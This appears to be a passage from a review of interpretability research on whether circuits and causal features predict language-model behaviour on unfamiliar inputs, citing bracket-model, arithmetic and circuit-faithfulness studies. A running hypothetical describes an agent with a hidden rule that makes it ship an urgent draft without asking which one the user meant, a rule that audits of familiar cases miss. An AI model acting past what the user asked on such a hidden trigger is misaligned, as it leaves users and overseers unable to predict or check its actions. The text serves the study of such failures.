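|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| Choosing a name, new language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.846 |

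Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings and improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. This is the best evidence so far that causal features are useful on unfamiliar inputs. The advantage was largest where researchers knew the mechanism well. For the exam questions, which range from law to algebra, they knew only that the model had to pick from several options. On the unaltered exam questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than the model's own confidence.

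Some variables in early layers had a causal effect, as the interchange test showed, but were poor predictors of correctness, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. The method also predicts whether an answer is right, rather than which option an agent will choose. To use it on Sam's draft, a researcher would first need a tested account of how the agent normally decides between shipping and asking.

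### Does the model use its usual circuit?

A researcher can also check whether a model uses the same components on a new kind of problem, even without knowing what those components compute. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 sums in numerals and in words. The median model solved 87.4% of the sums in numerals, but only 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

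For each model, the researchers used attribution patching to find the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for numerals, then measured how much these neurons contributed to each answer in words. Answers with a low contribution were almost always wrong, while those with a high contribution were more likely to be right, but not reliably, so the measure predicts failure better than success.

The model's uncertainty about its next token, a simpler signal, predicted correctness at least as well as its use of the numeral circuit. On Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English and 20.4% in Spanish, compared with 11.0% and 5.3% for circuit use. Circuit use still added some information in all three languages.

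Other work uses circuits to compare whole models. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) scored 48 image classifiers on how consistent each class's circuit was across image styles and how distinct it was from the circuits for other classes. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on new styles. They could help someone choose a classifier, but they don't predict how it will label a particular image.

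*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. Entrants receive a model's correct answer to an olympiad mathematics problem and have to predict whether the model will still succeed on altered versions of the problem. In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method used a known causal mechanism, so these results are baselines for causal methods.

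### Models that agree until the inputs change

Small models that perform equally well on familiar inputs pose the clearest challenge to causal prediction. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In training, every valid string was properly nested, such as "(()())", and every invalid string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed either by counting brackets or by checking their nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

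The researchers then tested strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. Sixty-six models accepted all of these strings, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. The other models fell in between, which means many followed neither rule consistently.

Attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict whether a model would reject unfamiliar ones. In some models, an attention head at the end of the string picked out positions where the closing brackets so far outnumbered the opening ones, which never happens in a nested string. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. Of all the models that rejected most of the new strings, 68% had the head.

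Knowing only how a model was built and trained gave better predictions than the head when the researchers had examples of similar models (AUC-ROC of 0.95 versus 0.85). For combinations of depth and training penalty that were missing from the examples, this information was close to useless (0.54), while the head still helped (0.73). Both predictions relied on hundreds of comparable models, which a researcher studying a single commercial model would not have.

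### When removing a predictor strengthens the rule

If these heads carried out the nesting rule, removing their attention patterns should weaken it. Li and colleagues replaced every attention pattern with uniform attention, so that each head attended equally to all earlier tokens. They separated two kinds of head:

- *Violation-detecting heads* always attend to the positions where too many brackets have closed. Models with these heads rejected fewer badly nested strings after the change.
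- *Sign-matching heads* attend to those positions only if the string also ends with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend to the rest. Models with these heads rejected more badly nested strings after the change.

The presence of sign-matching heads predicts nesting, even though their attention works against it. Removing one head's pattern at a time had weaker effects in the same directions. The heads may be a by-product of learning the rule, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

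The reversal appears only when heads are sorted by their behaviour on the new strings. When the researchers sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings, removing the attention patterns tended to weaken nesting for both kinds of head. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on the new ones. Someone with only familiar strings could therefore have used the heads to predict the rule, but not to tell which heads would work against it.

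Li and colleagues also trained 79 language models to turn English statements into questions, using training sentences on which two grammatical rules agreed. An attention pattern again helped predict which rule a model would use on new sentences, but removing it changed the results by less than one percentage point. The reversal with brackets therefore shows that what predicts a model's choice can differ from what causes it, but not that it usually does.

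The effects of ablation on familiar inputs poorly predicted its effects on new ones, with a correlation of 0.24. Making attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar bracket strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on new strings. The models may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but fail on new ones.

### Rules with no visible effect

Eighteen of the 30 one-layer models trained without a penalty on large weights accepted new strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected those that began with a closing one. This heuristic would get only about 75% of familiar strings right, since half of the invalid ones also begin with an opening bracket. The models got at least 99% of familiar strings right, so they could not have relied on the heuristic alone.

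Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Other one-layer models seemed to pass through a similar phase before they learned to count. All the one-layer models trained with the penalty ended up counting, which fits the idea that the penalty removes leftover circuits.

A simpler possible explanation is that the models accept a string only if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and begins with an opening bracket. This rule gives the right answer on every familiar string, because all the familiar strings with equal numbers begin with an opening bracket. The new strings always have equal numbers, so the rule's answer depends only on the first symbol. If so, the models would always check the first symbol, but the check would never change an answer on a familiar string.

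Patching could help decide between the two explanations. An experimenter could take the signal for "begins with a closing bracket" from an invalid string and copy it into a valid one. If the model requires both conditions, it should reject the valid string. Such an edit creates a combination that the data lacked, so it can sometimes reveal a rule that has no effect on any unedited input.

But this works only if some familiar input contains the rule's trigger. Suppose an agent's logit difference between shipping a draft and asking about it is

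$$L = 5m + 6u - 2$$

Here $m$ is 1 if exactly one draft matches the request, and $u$ is 1 if a matching draft is marked urgent. If none of the workspaces studied contains an urgent draft, $u$ is always 0, so patching it replaces 0 with 0 and has no effect. Attribution patching also gives zero, because it multiplies the gradient of 6 by a difference of 0. Researchers would correctly find that $m$ determines every choice in these workspaces, with $L = 3$ for one match and $L = -2$ for two. Suppose a user then asks for Sam's draft in a workspace that holds two, one of them urgent. Now $L = 4$, and the agent ships a draft without asking which one the user means.

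Setting $u$ to 1 by hand would have revealed the rule only if the researcher already knew which direction to edit. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same workspaces might have no feature for that direction.

This problem is especially serious for heuristic-driven models, because they have no single objective from which a researcher could infer how they treat urgent drafts. Even rules that fire in ordinary use are easy to miss if they fire rarely. If a rule fires at one decision point in 1,000, the chance that it never fires in a random sample of 500 is $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$. With 100 rules that rare, a researcher would miss about 61 on average.

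### Several explanations for the same results

In the urgent-draft example, a circuit with only $m$ and a circuit with both $m$ and $u$ each reproduce every choice in the studied workspaces. They disagree only when a draft is urgent. The available evidence therefore does not narrow the explanation down to one circuit, which in statistical terms means the circuit is not *identifiable*.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can fit a real network. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer, each with an average of 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect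 interchange accuracy.

Larger networks had more valid explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. No network in the main experiments had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation. These networks are tiny, though, and some of the explanations may differ only in unimportant ways. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from added noise, so the competing explanations predict the same answers and differ only in the intermediate steps. When a task has too many inputs to test, competing explanations can also predict different answers. In the bracket models, for example, counting and nesting both fit every familiar string but can predict different answers on unfamiliar ones.

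Different circuits can lead to the same predictions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divided inputs into frequency bands and searched for a circuit in each. The circuits usually worked almost as well on other bands as on their own, and the difference was statistically significant in only one model, Pythia-1B. This is encouraging for changes similar to the differences between bands, but it doesn't cover triggers that are missing from every band.

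### What a circuit's score depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that a circuit's faithfulness score can change greatly with small changes in how the test removes everything outside the circuit. Comparing scores may therefore not be a reliable way to choose between rival circuits. Researchers have to decide whether to remove whole components or only the connections between them, what to replace them with, and whether to do so at every token. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared had made all the same choices.

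The choice of ablation method affects what a circuit has to do. Mean ablation keeps whatever is the same in every test sentence, such as the fact that somebody is giving something, so a circuit can score well without the components that recognise giving. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the same circuit may fail. Both scores can be correct, because only zero ablation tests whether the circuit can recognise giving on its own.

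Circuits can also change when researchers repeat the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small on the name task and found the same connection could have very different effects on different sentences. They also searched for circuits using 100 resampled versions of each dataset. Small changes in the data or the search settings produced very different circuits. They recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap, to show which parts are stable.

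A more stable circuit does not necessarily describe the model better. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits with stability guarantees. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, its circuits reached an accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.78 for the full network. Circuits that are more accurate than the network must disagree with it on some photographs.

### Claims with a stated scope

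One response is to state the assumptions that would justify inferring a mechanism from an experiment. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that every paper with a causal claim should list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. For activation patching, the assumptions include that the edit activates no normally inactive pathway and that the chosen components account for every route to the output.

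Lin and Liu found no section on such assumptions in any of the ten papers they examined. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but the reviewers of that set saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and year, so they couldn't have known whether the main text contained such a section. The evidence for a widespread omission is weaker than "0 of 30" suggests, though the recommendation doesn't depend on that number.

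Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that the result of an edit holds only under the conditions tested. An edit that makes a model refuse one set of harmful requests may fail against a new way of tricking the model.

The pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if people can use it to predict and control what they care about. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but give the same predictions, and nobody has to choose between them. The comparison holds for two circuits only if they agree on every input that matters, not just on the inputs tested so far. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail in use.

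Narrower claims avoid much of this difficulty. Zavattari and colleagues can claim that an edit removes nearly all of Qwen2.5-3B's needless questions in their format, without claiming to have found the only cause of those questions. Other researchers can test this claim on new requests of the same kind, then on longer replies or different tools, and report where it stops being true. Zavattari and colleagues' rules for predicting when weight edits would succeed failed on new models, and the failure was informative because they had written the rules down first. Researchers should also compare claims about choices with predictions from behaviour alone, such as those based on distances in the maze.

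Counterfactual simulation could help detect when an explanation no longer covers an agent's behavior. In the workspace with two drafts for Sam, one of them urgent, the agent still correctly represents that more than one draft matches. If a researcher copied this information into familiar cases, the agent would ask a question, so the known mechanism would appear to be working. The researcher would see that something else had overridden it only by comparing this result with the agent's actual decision to ship. This comparison could be used to stop the draft before it went out, but not to predict the decision.
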